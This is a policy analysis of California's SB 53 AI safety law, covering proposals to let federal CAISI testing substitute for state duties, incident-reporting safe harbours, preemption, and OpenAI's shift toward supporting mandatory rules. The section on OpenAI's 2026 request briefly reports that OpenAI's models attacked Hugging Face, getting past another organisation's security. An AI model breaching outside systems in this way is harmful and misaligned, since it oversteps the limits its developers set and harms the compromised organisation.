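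When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the federal government still had no comprehensive framework. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says the new law put into effect recommendations from the expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave the lack of federal standards as a reason to go ahead, writing that California had an opportunity to lead "especially in the absence of" national AI safety standards. A year earlier, he had cited unfinished federal work while explaining why the state should gather more evidence.

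Newsom kept to the same course after federal testing had become well established. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, quotes the bill's author as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead. By then CAISI had stopped publishing most of its findings, so California could not have relied on them.

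## Proposals and laws that let federal participation count toward state duties

SB 1047 gave developers no credit for taking part in federal testing. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering the bill's successor, SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to have the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month with a much narrower provision that covers only incident reports.

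Both are forms of substituted compliance, in which meeting one government's requirements counts as meeting another's. For example, American derivatives regulators let some foreign banks follow their home country's rules instead of American ones, after comparing the two. This saves the company from doing the same work twice, and the regulator can still apply its own rules if needed.

### How substituted compliance works

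A state that wants to offer substituted compliance has to decide which duties the other government's rules must match. A federal rule on incident reports could reasonably replace a state one, but a federal test of a model, however thorough, can't replace a duty to protect whistleblowers. If the state compares the two systems only as a whole, it can overlook a gap in one area because the other government's rules are strong in another.

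Someone also has to compare the federal and state requirements. A legislature can write the result into a statute, which gives companies certainty but is slow to change. An agency can respond faster if it can read the federal rules. Companies that decide for themselves will tend to choose whichever rule is easier.

The company then has to show that it qualifies. A dated report, or a federal agency's confirmation that it received the report, shows that the company did what the rule required, whereas a signed agreement proves only that it joined a programme.

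The state also needs a way to end the arrangement if the federal government weakens or withdraws its rule. Since 2024, the federal government has revoked the order behind the first testing agreements, renamed the testing body twice and renegotiated the agreements in secret.

### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the company's request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He proposed letting a developer satisfy California's requirements by either entering into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or signing a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had a federal agreement and had just announced that it would sign the code, so it would have qualified under both options.

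Lehane's best argument in the letter was that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that a state could not, including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. The federal testers' work with government hackers and biologists supports this. A state reward for taking part in federal testing might also have brought in developers that had stayed out.

SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It does not require California to test models. CAISI's superior testing is therefore a poor reason to drop the companies' duties, though it is a good reason to encourage federal testing.

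Lehane's proposal also required developers to join, whatever the results. A developer could have signed an agreement, given CAISI a weak version of its model for three days and ignored the findings. Under the proposal as described in the letter, California would still have treated that developer as compliant. The letter did not specify what would happen if the developer later withdrew.

The European option had more substance because the code helps companies comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. But as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener pointed out, the AI Act has companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires them to post their plans publicly, though in less detail. The AI Act also applies to models offered in the EU, so a developer that released a model only in the United States might have satisfied California by signing the code while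 having no obligations to European regulators for that model.

### Checking the proposal duty by duty

The table compares the main duties in SB 53 with the public terms of the CAISI agreements. The last row shows a duty that was still in the bill when Lehane wrote.

| State duty | What federal testing is known to provide | Could it replace the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No equivalent | No |
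| Publish a report when releasing a model | Test results, mostly unpublished | No, but the results could inform the report |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Tests of some unreleased models | Partly, if the tests covered the same risks and the state saw the results |
| Report critical safety incidents | No known duty | No |
| Protect staff who report dangers | No equivalent | No |
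| Hire independent auditors, from 2030 | Tests of models, not of whether a company follows its plan | No |

Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement weeks after the letter. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes made the law less demanding for industry but did not add the general exemption OpenAI had asked for.

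The proposal could have harmed federal testing itself, as the whistleblower row shows. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain dangers to "a federal authority". Such an employee could rely on that protection if they believed their company had hidden a catastrophic risk from CAISI, but would have lost it if signing a CAISI agreement had exempted the company from the state law.

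Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so CAISI can test a model before its developer has to publish a release report. That report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A large developer would presumably have to mention CAISI's tests there, but would still have to publish its own assessment.

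### How SB 53 lets a federal rule replace incident reports

The California Legislature gave the power to approve a substitute to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a regulation of its own. The federal document must meet two conditions:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's;
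- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to use a designated document must declare this to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this as a safe harbour, but the developer must still publish release reports and a safety framework, send the state its summaries of internal risks, and protect whistleblowers.

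The office can designate only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, not testing agreements, so the clause gives no credit for joining a testing programme. Even a public memorandum between OpenAI and CAISI would not qualify unless its terms also appeared in one of those documents.

SB 53 can, however, make voluntary federal guidance binding. Suppose federal guidance advised developers to report incidents within ten days, the office designated that guidance, and a developer opted in. If the developer reported on day 12, it would violate California law, and a large developer could probably face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had not opted in, the same report would have met SB 53's own 15-day deadline. Opting in therefore commits a developer to the guidance, but this also gives developers a reason not to opt in when the guidance is stricter than state law.

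The office does not appear to have designated any federal document. The closest known candidate is the October 2026 federal guidance on incident readiness, which advises developers to notify the government of incidents and defines them broadly. The office would still have to decide whether the guidance's advice on timing and content matched California's requirements. Executive Order 14409 is a poor candidate because it deals with testing models for hacking ability before release.

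A designation in California would not change a developer's duties in New York or Illinois, because each state would have to accept the federal rule under its own law. A federal rule on incident reports also could not replace the independent audits that Illinois requires.

#### What California might no longer see

The federal rule does not have to require reports to California. If a developer opted in and reported only to a federal agency, the Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident late or not at all. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. That summary would omit incidents reported only to a federal agency unless the agency shared them with the office.

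Letting companies report only to a federal agency might be acceptable if the agency could respond faster and kept the state informed. It would be a bad arrangement if the agency kept the reports secret, because the state would give up information about dangers to its own residents to save companies from sending a second copy.

A federal substitute also only has to match SB 53, whose standard is low. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold, so a federal rule could exclude a similar attack and still be equivalent. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If so, the state would also struggle to check compliance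 with a federal substitute.

#### When the federal rule changes

SB 53 requires the office to revoke a designation once the federal document no longer meets the conditions. It sets no deadline for this, so the designation could remain in effect while the office prepares the revocation.

In the earlier example, the federal government might extend its ten-day deadline to 60 days on 1 March. A developer then discovers an incident on 10 March and reports it 50 days later, on 29 April. If the office does not revoke the designation until June, the developer can argue that it complied with the designated guidance. The state could reply that the office had approved only the earlier version. The office could avoid this dispute by designating a dated version of the guidance, so that later federal changes would have no effect without its approval.

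A change in California law could also end a designation. If the legislature required companies to report a wider range of incidents, the designated federal rule might no longer be equivalent. The office would then have to revoke the designation, and companies would have to report under state law again until a federal rule matched the new requirements.

SB 53 takes a similar approach to definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms that decide which models and companies the law covers. The department must follow a definition in a federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. It must also consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 would meet both criteria poorly because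 it is classified.

#### The exception for federal contracts

A federal agreement might displace part of SB 53 in another way. Like SB 1047, the law has an exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. But GovBuddy's copy of SB 53 lacks the wording that limited SB 1047's exception to the products and services under the contract.

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the involvement of outside evaluators when they release a model. If a testing contract required a company to keep CAISI's involvement secret, the company might lawfully omit CAISI from its report. Its other duties would remain, and an ordinary memorandum is probably not a contract. Still, a private agreement that the state had never read would limit what the public could learn, and no one would have checked whether a federal duty had replaced the state one.

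### Preemption

Under SB 53, the state chooses which federal document can substitute for a state duty and can revoke its approval. Preemption removes that choice, because a state duty that Congress validly displaces no longer applies, even if Congress does not replace it.

OpenAI proposed a version of this less than a month after Newsom signed SB 53. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) recommended that Congress protect companies that partnered with CAISI by preempting state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. As in the August letter, a company would have earned its exemption by taking part in federal testing, but California could not have refused or ended the arrangement.

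The proposal would have given companies a strong incentive to join, which the voluntary programme lacked. Lehane also wanted CAISI to have more staff and to report every year on its evaluations, which would have made it a better partner. But the proposal would not have required companies to take on federal duties equal to the state duties they escaped. It would also have exempted sensitive technical data that companies gave CAISI from public records requests. There are good security reasons for such an exemption, but together with preemption it would have left the public with less information than SB 53 provides.

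In December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. The order did not make federal testing a substitute for state duties. A federal disclosure standard could displace state rules on publication or incident reports, but its terms would determine whether it required as much as those rules.

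Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. A clause that overrode every state law on frontier safety would remove state whistleblower protection, but one limited to state rules on evaluating models would not.

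### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger state law

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

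OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for safeguards has an interest in making its competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers but might also be necessary.

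In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national rules, including common testing and independent assessments. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI now supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also backed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

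This undercuts the company's position of a year earlier. If voluntary commitments are not enough, a voluntary agreement with CAISI can't be enough to satisfy a state safety law. Lehane's September post did not repeat the request to exempt CAISI's partners from state law. He still preferred a federal requirement for independent assessments, because the federal government could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information, but he wanted the states to keep acting until Congress did.

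Some observers doubted how much had changed. The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 53, thought OpenAI's claim to have supported the law was "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. But he welcomed the specific request, since many policymakers had not yet accepted that a model could be dangerous before its release. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that he was also pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits.

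### The cost of many different rules

Critics sometimes give too little weight to the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that some could slow innovation without improving safety. Most of the bills had little to do with catastrophic risk, but developers still needed lawyers to identify those that did.

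Even laws with the same wording can burden businesses and reduce safety when several states enforce them separately. Officials in three states might disagree about whether an incident "materially increased" catastrophic risk. During an attack, the engineers trying to contain a model might also have to answer questions from three agencies. Each extra copy of a report on an unfixed security flaw is another copy that could be stolen.

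They would affect smaller companies most. SB 53 imposes its most extensive duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical incidents.

California accepted part of this argument within its own borders. SB 53 prevents cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The same reasoning could also apply to differences between states, such as California and New York. But California imposed state duties when it barred local ones, and Congress has not yet passed a comparable national law.

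Anthropic (2025) faced the same problem when it endorsed SB 53. It preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws but did not want to wait for agreement in Washington. It thought that, without a legal requirement, developers could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

### When substitution would be sound

States could accept one federal incident form, and the federal agency could send each state a copy of the completed form the same day. This could remove most of the duplicated work without weakening state law. The developer would write one report and answer most questions through one office. If the agency stopped forwarding reports, the developer would have to send them directly to the states.

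Other duties would need a federal counterpart of the same kind. A federal audit could replace a state audit if it covered the same questions, the auditor was independent, and the state could read the result. A CAISI evaluation could replace a state-required test of the same risk if CAISI had adequate access to the model and the developer had to address the findings. But the evaluation could not show whether the developer had followed its safety plan in the months after the test.

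States can also adopt a federal standard and enforce it themselves. AB 1864, one of the bills OpenAI endorsed in September, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Companies would have one technical standard to learn, and California could act against those that ignored it. This works only if the standard is public and the state can respond when the federal government changes it.

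The White House's testing framework does not meet even the first of those conditions. California is not allowed to read the federal rules, so it can't compare them with its own, and a developer's assurance that the two are equivalent would not be enough. If the administration published the framework's procedures, states could give companies credit for the parts that matched state duties.
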